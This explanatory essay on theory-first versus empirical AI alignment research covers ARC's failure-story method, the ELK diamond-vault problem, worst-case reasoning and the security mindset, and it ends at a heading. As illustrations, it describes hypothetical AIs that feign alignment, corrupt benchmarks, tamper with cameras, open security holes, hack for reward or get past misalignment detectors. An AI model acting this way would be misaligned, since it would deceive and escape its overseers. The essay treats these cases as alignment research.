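# The dispute over theory-first, worst-case research in AI alignment

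## What the two sides disagree about

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how to work on it. Some favor theory-first research and want a method that survives scrutiny on paper, in the worst circumstances anyone can describe, before they invest mainly in experiments. Others prefer empirical iteration, in which they build a method, test it on existing models, fix what fails and start again on the next models. Hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form.

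The systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so developers can know what a network does without knowing why. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model. Anyone can give it a batch of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can work out that number by analysing the network. Paul Christiano is executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for formal explanations of what networks do. He thinks this lack of understanding is at the root of the alignment problem, because people who cannot explain why a network works cannot say which change in its inputs will make it stop working.

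### The basic terms

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to design a computing cluster and scores each design with benchmark programs. An aligned agent would design a fast cluster, but a misaligned one might find it easier to corrupt the benchmarks, which would raise the score and leave the company with a slow cluster. Christiano (2021) mentions this case in *My research methodology*, and uses the term "egregious misalignment" for something worse, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

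Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training and testing in order to pursue other goals later. For example, an AI whose only aim was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, since developers deploy the systems that evaluate well. Christiano worries that training would then reinforce that aim, and that more training might make such a system smarter without correcting its aim. He does not think current models are like this, and describes them as obsessed with the task in front of them, though already aware that people are evaluating them. An aligned system and a deceptively aligned one can both pass every test, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests.

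An adversary model is a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and can compute. Someone writing a program that unzips files might assume an attacker who has read the source code and chooses every byte of the file but cannot alter the program. Christiano used unzipping as an analogy when readers questioned his 2021 post. He argued that well-written code should prevent a malicious file from making a computer log keystrokes and send them to a remote server, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. Under the worst-case standard, an AI method must likewise work in every situation that the stated assumptions do not exclude. With a language model, the attacker may be a user, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a worst-case prompt from an adversary among the ways a trained system can fail. The attacker may also be the model itself, which makes it much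 harder to write down what the attacker knows.

A guarantee is a conclusion about behaviour that follows by proof from stated assumptions. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid, and engineers prove that the grid stays stable for any pattern of demand below some limit. Their proof covers the grid as their equations describe it, so if the equations leave out a worn transformer, the real grid may fail even though the theorem is true. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme for proofs of roughly this kind. Its director, Nora Ammann, grants in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that a direct proof for a grid under neural control may not be feasible.

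Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth the time before there are results to go by. A mathematician uses it to pick a definition that years of later theorems will depend on. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 to combine theory with experiment, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also points out that some fields already reward taste by giving larger laboratories to professors who chose well early in their careers.

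### Standard, order and share

People who argue about theory and experiment tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a method must come with a guarantee or whether accumulated evidence is enough. The second is whether the work has to come before developers build more capable systems or can go on alongside. The third is how to divide money and people. An answer to one does not settle the others. Christiano, for example, wants a very demanding standard and still wants experiments to start today.

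The table shows where five parties stand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on technical alignment from 2000 until about 2022. It now works mainly to warn about the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (MIRI, 2025). The empirical teams at AI companies have no single shared position, so their row relies on Resolution's description and on *Import AI 461*, an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

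| Party | Standard | Order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and ARC | No plausible story of failure; no literal proof expected | Start with theory, run applied work in parallel | A small part of the field for fundamentally new methods |
| MIRI | Justified confidence far beyond what anyone has now | Halt first, build only after understanding has changed | Mostly communications and governance |
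| ARIA, under Ammann | Quantitative guarantees, now for what AI systems produce | Build verification tools while AI advances | More for tools, less for training models |
| Resolution | Principled reasons for confidence, short of proof | Theory and experiment together, before superintelligence | Far more for theory-based bets |
| Company teams, as Clark and Resolution describe them | Failures observed and reduced | Alongside each generation of models | Mostly experiments |

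The two sides disagree less about the standard a scheme should meet than the word "guarantee" suggests. Christiano does not expect a proof of safety, but at best convincing arguments plus some years in which people try to think of a plausible failure and cannot. A reader of his 2021 post described five possible standards. At the first, developers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how their scheme works. At the second, they have tried hard to imagine failures, and failure no longer looks like the most likely outcome. At the third, they can think of no plausible failure, and at the fourth, none that is even logically and physically possible. The fifth adds a written argument with concrete premises, each very likely to be true. The reader placed Christiano at the third. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between the third and fourth, that the written argument was a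 further stopping point, and that the further one goes, the more he expects experiments to replace this kind of theory.

ARIA came closest to asking for guarantees in the strict sense. Its 2024 plan was to show frontier AI doing useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme now aims to check the code, hardware designs and control systems that AI produces. Resolution wants asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training time, data and similar quantities grow large enough. It plans to prove this under assumptions about training, not for neural networks as they are, and then to bring practice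 as close to those assumptions as it can.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an Anthropic report on AI agents that do alignment research, is an example of accumulated evidence. The agents' methods reduced ten alignment failures with only about 2,400 training examples, though the researchers caution that this finding does not directly apply to alignment overall. Both sides accept that measurements show something about the situations measured, but they disagree about how much confidence those measurements justify in other situations. Resolution objects that company methods are "essentially reactive". It argues that they work but give no principled account of when they will stop working, and so give little reason for confidence about long real-world tasks, which no one can fully rehearse.

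Doing theory before experiments matters most to people who think the decisive attempt cannot be repeated. In an older essay, *MIRI's Approach*, the institute wanted unusually high confidence in a superintelligent agent's safety before anyone began testing it online. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to launching space probes. Engineers cannot retrieve a probe after launch or fix large classes of error with a software update, so good engineers prepare with extreme paranoia beforehand. A comment under *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from experiments before then. He rejects the second claim and expects to learn a lot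 by trial and error.

"Theory-first" describes Christiano only loosely. In 2021 he was excited about starting with theory because he could discard bad ideas quickly with pen and paper, but he wanted applied work at the same time. He thought that teams needed the practice, that experiments might reveal things nobody had thought of, and that there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. He expected applied spending to exceed theoretical spending by orders of magnitude even after a theoretical success.

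By 2026 Christiano had grown less hopeful that watching today's methods break down would suggest how to fix them. Some people expect it to, but he would not count on it. In his view, a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward could become one that tries to take over a government just by getting smarter, without any surprising new idea. This is in slight tension with his faith in trial and error, but the two are compatible, because an experiment can show that a method fails without suggesting what should replace it.

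Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods, which makes ARC a backup plan. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He calls that an exceptional opportunity for a project of its size.

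He makes one of the main arguments against it himself. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he says it is fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will lose control anyway because they implement them poorly. Someone who fears that outcome most should probably work on improving implementation. The commenter he was answering raised the opposite objection, doubting that there are any "existing techniques" worth the name beyond ever more training by reward. If the commenter is right, 20–30% is too low and the backup deserves more than a small share.

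The other parties have different reasons for how they divide their resources. Resolution thinks safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and it has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving to widen the field. ARIA moved £18 million that it had set aside for training models into verification tools. MIRI projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which is largely governance work. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. Its standard is perhaps the most demanding of all, but it spends little on trying to meet it because it judged in its 2024 strategy that the field is very unlikely to make progress fast enough.

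### A dispute of taste

All of these answers rest on judgement, because the evidence that would decide between them arrives after the choice. Researchers can't know whether a method still works on a system far more capable than people until someone has built one, and by then they will have spent the money and the years. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the bleakest version of this argument. It argues that in most sciences evidence eventually forces researchers to drop a mistaken theory, but in alignment that evidence would be a hostile superintelligence, and no one would be left to write a better theory. The point about timing holds even for people who find that ending far-fetched.

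The 2021 discussion shows how much the dispute depends on taste. Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no visible plausible failure, and said his optimism about whether the task was possible came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of these was that egregious misalignment felt like a strange failure that competent designers should be able to avoid. A reader called that a bizarre way to describe the default result of optimising for almost anything. Neither had facts that the other lacked. People who cast Christiano as the champion of theory tend to miss that, in his estimate, his hopes for new alignment technology removed perhaps 25–50% of the total risk. More of his disagreement with the reader came from thinking it far more likely that improvised methods would keep working until early AI systems had changed the situation completely.

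Some evidence does come sooner. Christiano says ARC's present bet is specific enough that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. He also rereads his 2016 sketch of what powerful AI would look like and finds it a good description of 2026. That is a fair test of taste, though it took ten years and he judged the result himself. But an early failure at ARC would count against ARC's particular idea, not against theoretical work in general, and a good year for empirical methods would be weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Handing the research to AI systems may not help much either. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the possibility that some alignment research is especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences, and Resolution expects that some mistakes will be very hard to catch where work depends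 on taste.

The parties also disagree about how much time is left for slow research. Capabilities are advancing quickly. Clark reported that the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest part of a new coding benchmark and predicted a score of 70% by June 2027, then had to add a note that a newer model had since reached about 30%. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and wants AI to speed up the theory. Christiano expects that even a good effort to buy time would yield months or years, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt that lasts until understanding has changed drastically.

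## How alignment schemes are tested on paper

Christiano tests his ideas on paper first because he expects to find out quickly that most of them are bad. *My research methodology* describes the process. He thinks of a way to train an aligned AI, tries to tell a plausible story about how it fails, then repairs or drops the idea and begins again. A story counts against a scheme if it ends with an egregiously misaligned AI, or if the scheme turns out to be uncompetitive, meaning that the aligned system costs much more or does much less than an unaligned one would. The second condition rules out schemes that avoid danger only by making the AI weak.

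A single story is enough to rule a scheme out, and the story need not be likely. Nisan, a reader of the post, pointed out that this has a familiar logical form. Christiano wants to show that there is a proposal x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y. Checking a candidate against every world at once is hard, so the routine breaks the job up:

1. Choose a proposal x and start an empty list of bad worlds.
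2. Look for a world in which x fails. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add that world to the list.
3. Look for a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

Computer scientists use the same method to write and check programs automatically, and in many of those cases a machine can confirm that no counterexample remains. Christiano can only look for a counterexample and not find one, which is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how good he and his colleagues are at finding counterexamples.

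Christiano works on several schemes at a time, along with several stories about how they could fail. When he has no story against a family of schemes, he looks for one that would defeat them all. Ofer, another reader, offered such a story against every scheme that uses helper models to supervise stronger ones. Perhaps any helper capable enough to be useful is also capable enough to be dangerous, and developers could not tell whether it is dangerous without another helper. If Christiano still has no story, he describes the scheme in more detail, because a precise scheme is easier to break. If a fully precise scheme survives, he thinks people should implement it and see how it works.

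More often he expects all his schemes to look doomed. He then studies the stories and tries to design a new scheme that handles their difficulties. If he can't think of one, he checks whether the stories contradict themselves or anything he knows. Sometimes he adds an assumption about the world and throws out the stories that violate it. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI would do to gain influence.

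If the stories hold up and he still has no scheme, he tries to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second way to succeed. This might yield a simple hard case in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable, or an extra fact about the world that any workable scheme would need. A reader compared this with advice from Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing. She and her colleagues would try to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm for it until they got stuck again.

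### Three schemes and the stories against them

Christiano's first example is human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will record after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for a plan whose video would get a high rating.

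In the story of how this scheme fails, the predictive model captures reality better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways the model predicts correctly but no rater could see or understand. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. The search would choose such a plan because it looks for the highest rating. Christiano adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. For example, the plan might alter some configuration files to open a security hole that nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. He thinks a failure like this is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, but the routine only requires it to be consistent with what he knows.

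One reader retold the story with goblins who build an AI as smart as an average human and have it assemble Ikea furniture. The goblins forget about things they can't see, so the AI can switch off the cameras, drag in furniture from the office next door and get a high score for seeming to make it appear by magic.

Iterated amplification is an attempt to fix this problem. Developers train assistants to help the raters, for example by pointing out consequences of a plan that the raters had missed. Related proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, rely on similar help. To find a case where all these proposals fail, Christiano supposes that the AI learned about the world by comparing a huge number of possible physical models with video data and keeping one that fits well. The chosen model also predicts events off-screen, such as what code is running on a computer. These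 predictions are economically valuable and have no close substitute.

The search for this model was far more complex than anything the finished AI can compute when someone uses it, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in its weights. So nobody can split the search into small pieces for assistants, and the raters cannot access the off-screen predictions. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind those who do, but using it brings back the problem of the hacked cameras, because the tampering happens where developers cannot look. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, gave a simpler example. An AI might learn a language just from a large amount of text in it, then seek power whenever it works in that language, and its overseers might not be able to detect this even with help.

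In imitative generalization, the developers instead search for a model of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and use to predict the same video. The developers favour models that people find plausible. If this works, people could use the model themselves to figure out whether someone is hacking the camera.

In Christiano's story against the simplest version, the AI models the world as atoms and predicts what people do by simulating the atoms they consist of. There is also an easy way to read the video data off the simulation. A person who wants to predict the video needs all the low-level facts, but no facts about how atoms relate to people, computers or anything else they care about. In a standard version of such a search, each model's score is log P(model) + log P(data | model). Adding a statement that links atoms to familiar objects lowers the first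 term, because it makes the model more complicated, and leaves the second unchanged. The search therefore favours leaving out the statements that people needed.

A reader asked why the people in this story wouldn't notice that they could not predict anything important and then send the AI back to search again. They probably would, but unless the next search found something better, they would have no usable model, and the scheme would fail for being uncompetitive.

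### What counts as plausible

The atom story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that has to include the computer itself. Christiano noticed this after a little inspection, but it did not rescue imitative generalization. An AI that reasons about some of the world in a rough, high-level way could still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or merely alien to people, and the same difficulty would return. He concluded that this revised story could probably happen. The check caught a real mistake, though a sceptic might ask what kind of mistake would have changed the verdict.

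He calls a story plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. This definition is circular, and Shah pressed him on it with a story that seems to work against any scheme. Developers train a model and fail to consider some circumstance C. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails when C comes about. If this story counts as plausible, no scheme can pass.

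Christiano answered that he starts from roughly that story but then has to explain why the rule and the circumstance would lead the AI to kill people. He usually begins by describing a particular model that behaves well in training and could plausibly turn lethal outside it. He then tries to refute the story by finding another model that does even better in training, or that training would reach more easily. If he can't, he adds detail and tries again. Nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one, so he stops after a limited number of rounds and accepts that the story is plausible enough. Shah did not object to the method, but said it took a fair amount of intuition and that he could not yet apply it himself.

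Christiano agreed that moving beyond Shah's all-purpose story takes discretion. Ben Pace, who curated the post for the forum LessWrong, admired it but said it takes judgement to decide whether a story is plausible and whether an algorithm is precise enough or doomed. Two careful people could therefore follow the routine and discard different schemes. Pace was also not sure that he would have chosen AI assistants as the second step.

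### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) applied the routine to one problem at much greater length. The problem, ELK for short, is how to get a model to report what it knows but its outputs do not show. The paper's example is a diamond in a vault with automated defences against theft. In the set-up, as recapped in the later post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, developers train a predictor that takes the vault's video stream and a plan for operating its machinery and predicts the next frames. A planner then looks for plans that, according to the predictor, will leave a diamond showing in the video. One such plan would be to put a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility that someone replaces the diamond with a fake. The set-up is essentially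 a simplified version of the human-feedback scheme, with one camera and one question.

Training the model to answer "is the diamond in the vault?" on cases where people know the answer, the obvious repair, cannot separate a model that gives the true answer from one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. In those cases the two answers are the same. They differ only when someone has faked what the cameras show, and then the people who supply the training answers are wrong too.

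*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws on long conversations with Christiano, describes day-to-day work on ELK. The researcher works out by hand what should happen in a few cases and tries quick algorithms, or "potshots", on realistic ones. When these fail, he builds toy cases small enough to write out formally, looks for a general rule that gives the right answer in all of them, and then tries to find a case where the rule fails. He usually spends a day or two on each kind of work and would start to worry after about three days on one.

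One toy case has a diamond, d, two sensors, x and y, and two possible hacks, hx and hy. A model that outputs "d" correctly reports whether the diamond is safe. A model that outputs "x and y" wrongly reports the sensors instead, though the two outputs match as long as nobody interferes. A third candidate, "d and not hx and not hy", also gives the same output in ordinary cases, but its output is "no" when the diamond is safe and someone has hacked a sensor. The researcher was unsure whether to accept this candidate. That uncertainty is easier to notice in one line of logic than in a network with billions of weights.

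The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals that would get models to answer straightforward questions honestly, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* follow the steps that Nisan described. When several people sent in a similar idea, ARC might post it with a counterexample, and every later entry then had to deal with that counterexample and all the earlier ones. ARC warned that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion. In the comments, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought existing counterexamples already covered, and asked ARC to explain why.

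In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $20,000 for Sam Marks as the largest award. Over the whole contest in early 2022, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, well below the $50,000 maximum. Including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, it awarded $274,000. The contest suggests that people outside ARC can learn this method, which partly answers Shah's doubt, though ARC both set the counterexamples and judged the replies.

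Other researchers have tested ELK on real models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging for these models, in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves. It doesn't meet the worst-case standard, because someone can still describe a network in which the probe picks up what a person would believe instead of the right answer.

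### Whether the method is fast

*My research methodology* gives three reasons why the higher standard might make the work easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple or extreme toy cases, because a good scheme has to work in those cases too. And a scheme that survives many different stories has a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like.

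One reader accepted only the last of these. He argued that people would probably have to understand a scheme's behaviour anyway to show that it works in every plausible case. Christiano replied that current schemes are far from surviving even the toy cases, so for now researchers can make fast progress by finding ways they fail. He left open how close a scheme that survived would be to one that works, but suspected it would have the right basic shape. The argument for speed therefore applies mostly to discarding bad schemes, and gives little indication of how long it takes to find a good one.

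Christiano's history suggests that even discarding a scheme can be slow. He took years to find a story of how iterated amplification could fail, though the story takes only a paragraph to tell. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. He blames much of the delay on his move to applied work in 2016, but he also says that what a safe scheme had to do was unclear to him then, and that he worked through many examples before it became clear.

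He puts the odds of finding a scheme without a plausible failure at 25–50%, partly because of how theoretical problems tend to turn out. He thinks people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, so an alignment method might do the same. Still, he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach.

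### Unrealistic networks and vague problems

Many people object that real networks do not look like the ones in the stories, because none will learn to simulate atoms or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful models to do things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, among many others. He doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking will succeed on complicated thinking, and he knows of no alignment scheme that works because the model is messy. A larger network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be made up entirely of such parts. He does rule out stories in which the AI is too weak to understand roughly what people want.

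This justifies discarding a scheme that fails on a toy case, but gives little reason to trust one that passes. The reader who doubted the speed argument worried that solutions to toy problems often do not carry over to practical ones. Christiano thinks a scheme could well pass the simple cases and fail the complicated ones, so he proposes starting with the simple ones and then moving on.

The other common objection is that the problem is too vague for theory. A computer scientist looking for a worst case might name a graph, a network of points and lines, on which an algorithm runs slowly. Such a graph can be described completely, unlike a story about the world. Christiano grants that the computer scientist's sense of a hard case is better grounded, but he considers this mostly a difference of degree, since theorists seldom write out the whole graph either. He also notes that early cryptographers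 worked from informal stories before they had definitions. He can make some of his own stories exact in the ways that matter to him. For a toy AI that reasons by deduction, for example, he can specify the formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, then show why it ends up misaligned.

His reply works well for toy cases like that one, but less well for stories about cameras, emails and outside attackers, where the imprecision is in the world itself. Few people were taking his approach in 2021, and he thought it was too early to say that alignment was taking unusually long to become precise.

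A scheme that survived all this would still need a great deal of testing, since Christiano does not expect a proof of safety. Before anyone used it where failure would be catastrophic, he would want people to attack it with hostile inputs and to make the training process as bad as the safety argument's assumptions allow. Paper arguments can also leave out numbers that determine whether a scheme is usable. A theorist might show that alignment multiplies the cost of training by some bounded factor, but developers would have to run experiments to learn whether that factor was 1.01 or 101.

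## When it is reasonable to assume the worst case

Under Christiano's routine, a story can rule out a scheme without being likely. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thinks alignment researchers have several different reasons for working this way and often confuse them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) he separates six:

- Something is optimising against the developers. An unaligned AI proposes actions, ten smart people check them for hidden traps, and the AI looks for a trap that they will miss.
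- Most of the space is bad. Nobody is looking for a bad outcome, but most of the outcomes that could come up are bad.
- Researchers want a general solution. A method that works under harsh assumptions also works under milder ones, which is why cryptographers assume an eavesdropper who reads every message.
- Effort should go where it matters most. Extra work changes the outcome more in some possible worlds than in others, and those may be worse than the world a researcher expects.
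- Many small risks add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels the training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible.
- Planners are too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped with the post, suggested this one.

Mary Phuong proposed splitting the subject into two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should work on scenarios where they do, however likely those are. These are separate questions because someone can spend a career working on disasters and still expect a good outcome.

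### Searching and drawing at random

Suppose an AI has a million possible plans and one of them is catastrophic. If it picks a plan at random, the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If it examines every plan and ranks the catastrophic one highest, catastrophe is certain. The share of bad plans is therefore little help in judging safety unless we also know how the AI chooses.

There are cases in between. A searcher that looks for the bad plan by trying plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it within a thousand tries, 63% within a million and over 99% within five million.

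Yudkowsky used a larger input space in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, it would not misbehave before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find a bad input. The attacker needs that understanding, because blind guessing would work no better for an enemy than for an ordinary user. Shlegeris allows for this, saying a critic can answer him by arguing that nothing is selecting for bad actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard for any adversary to find.

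Selection can also cause trouble without hostility. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, made this point in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) using draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts draws below −4.)

His other example concerns small mistakes in the target. Someone draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick will be near 0 or near 1, with roughly equal chances, and changing the target to 0.501 hardly matters. With a huge number of them, the pick is almost certainly close to 1 for a target of 0.499 and close to 0 for a target of 0.501. An error that has little effect under weak optimisation can therefore determine the result under strong optimisation.

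### What gradient descent selects for

Gradient descent, the usual training process, adjusts a network's weights in small steps. It has no intent to harm anyone, though a misaligned model it produces might. Shlegeris wrote his post just after noticing that he had been confusing the two.

The difference affects what counts as progress. Suppose training could end in any of 1,000 models with equal probability, and ten of them are misaligned. A technique that removes five of the ten cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.5%. Now suppose developers already have a misaligned model that can get past their checks in ten ways. If they block five, it uses one of the other five, and they have gained almost nothing. Shlegeris concludes that how common misaligned models are matters for training, since a model that never comes into existence can't interfere with anything. Once a misaligned model exists, any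 remaining gap in the checks matters.

He applies this to an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that more training paths can lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. They don't claim that training aims at deception. If half the models that training might produce were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of a good outcome, whereas a capable adversary would leave them almost no chance.

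Garrabrant's point complicates this, because gradient descent favours models with high scores rather than drawing models at random. If misaligned models score even slightly better than aligned ones, heavy training may find one although they are rare. A deceptively aligned model, for example, would score very well. The relevant number is therefore how often training produces a misaligned model, which may be quite different from the share of all possible models that are misaligned.

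How developers use their tests also matters. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, compares two ways of looking for a French speaker. One person asks people to translate a phrase until someone can, and finds a real French speaker. Another puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can ask for a million pounds in French. A passer-by who can't speak French gets the sentence from ChatGPT and collects the money. By analogy, developers who train a model against their misalignment test reward the model for passing by any means. The test keeps some of its value if they only use it to choose among finished models.

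How useful an imperfect alignment test is depends on the share of models that are aligned to begin with. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concedes that this is poor. If half of all models were aligned, the same test would raise the chance from 50% to 67%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, argues that developers should train on some imperfect measures of alignment and hold others back, partly so that they can still measure alignment afterwards.

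### Where extra work counts most

Shlegeris's argument about effort starts from a guess about the shape of the problem. Suppose the chance of success, p, depends on how far alignment progress, a, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, d, along a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A little more progress then raises p in proportion to the slope of the curve, p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.01 or 0.99, so the same small step raises p about 25 times as much at even odds as in a nearly hopeless or nearly safe world.

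An optimist might give an 80% probability to an easy world where the chance of success is 99%, 15% to a middling world where it is 50%, and 5% to a hard world where it is 1%. This person expects success about 87% of the time. Multiplying each world's probability by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success in that world, shows where extra work would help most. The middling world accounts for about 82% of the benefit, the easy world for 17% and the hard world for 1%. A pessimist who gives 5% to the easy world and 80% to the hard one expects success only 13% of the time, but the middling world still accounts for 82% of the benefit.

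Optimists should therefore work on a world worse than the one they expect, and pessimists on a better one. Shlegeris reaches the same conclusion, and says that many prominent alignment researchers think disaster is much less likely than not but focus on surprisingly bad scenarios for roughly this reason. But "worst case" is the wrong name for these scenarios, since the worst world contributes almost nothing to the calculation. The calculation leaves out how many people already work on each world and how much work on one would help in another.

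Yudkowsky had used the same curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), where a security expert called Coral refuses to believe she can rescue a careless company that builds trading drones. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves the odds fivefold brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. A project with a 15% chance is worth helping, because the same improvement would raise its chance to about 47%.

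The company's investor then suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, since otherwise she can't win. Coral answers that a person might do this once in a lifetime, because unlikely assumptions multiply. Three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true have a 0.1% chance of all being true. This limits how far a pessimist can take Shlegeris's advice. It makes sense to aim at one world that is better than expected, but a plan that needs several pieces of luck is back on the flat part of the curve.

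### The security mindset

Yudkowsky's case for extreme caution relies mainly on the danger from optimisation. "Security mindset" is a phrase he took from the security expert Bruce Schneier, and his 2017 dialogue contains roughly this argument:

1. A complex system can enter states that its designers never imagined, and some of them are harmful.
2. A strong enough search will find such states even if they are very rare. The search may be an attacker's, but any process that selects for unusual states will do.
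3. Designers who block the attacks they can think of will miss some.
4. They should therefore rest safety on as few assumptions as possible and check each one.
5. A powerful AI is itself a strong search, so people who build one need to work this way.

Yudkowsky's main example is password storage. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia encrypts the password file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly gets them all. Someone with the deeper skill stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password but not recover it. The passwords' security then no longer depends on keeping attackers from reading the disk.

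His AI example is a system that improves itself overnight. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power so fast, he replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, and that the system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a person approves it. More generally, developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something. Developers whose AI would do harm if it suddenly gained enormous power have already built the wrong thing, even if such a gain is unlikely.

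He also shows how to turn a hope into claims that people can check. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes a claim that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about as hard to guess as a random pick from 10^15 possibilities) and a claim that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The second claim follows from three smaller ones, that the system makes each connection wait a second between tries, that an attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. These limits allow about 780 billion tries, which gives the attacker less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password.

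Yudkowsky could only sketch the equivalent claim for AI. In his sketch, some settings of a network's weights would make it work out how to kill its programmers, but gradient descent on a particular loss function reaches only a region with certain properties, which none of those settings have. He admits that this is still far from a properly reduced claim. But it is about where training leads, and training is the part of the process that Shlegeris says is not hostile.

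The mindset slows development and limits what a product can do. Coral says OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what its more popular rival Ubuntu does. She expects a secure version of a novel project to take at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. She also accepts that many products don't need the mindset, and that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible if a failure destroys nothing important. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention made the same point about banks, which lose some money to fraud every year and reasonably decline to pay for everything security experts want. So the argument also needs the premise that a single failure could be too large to absorb.

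### Pope's objection and the replies

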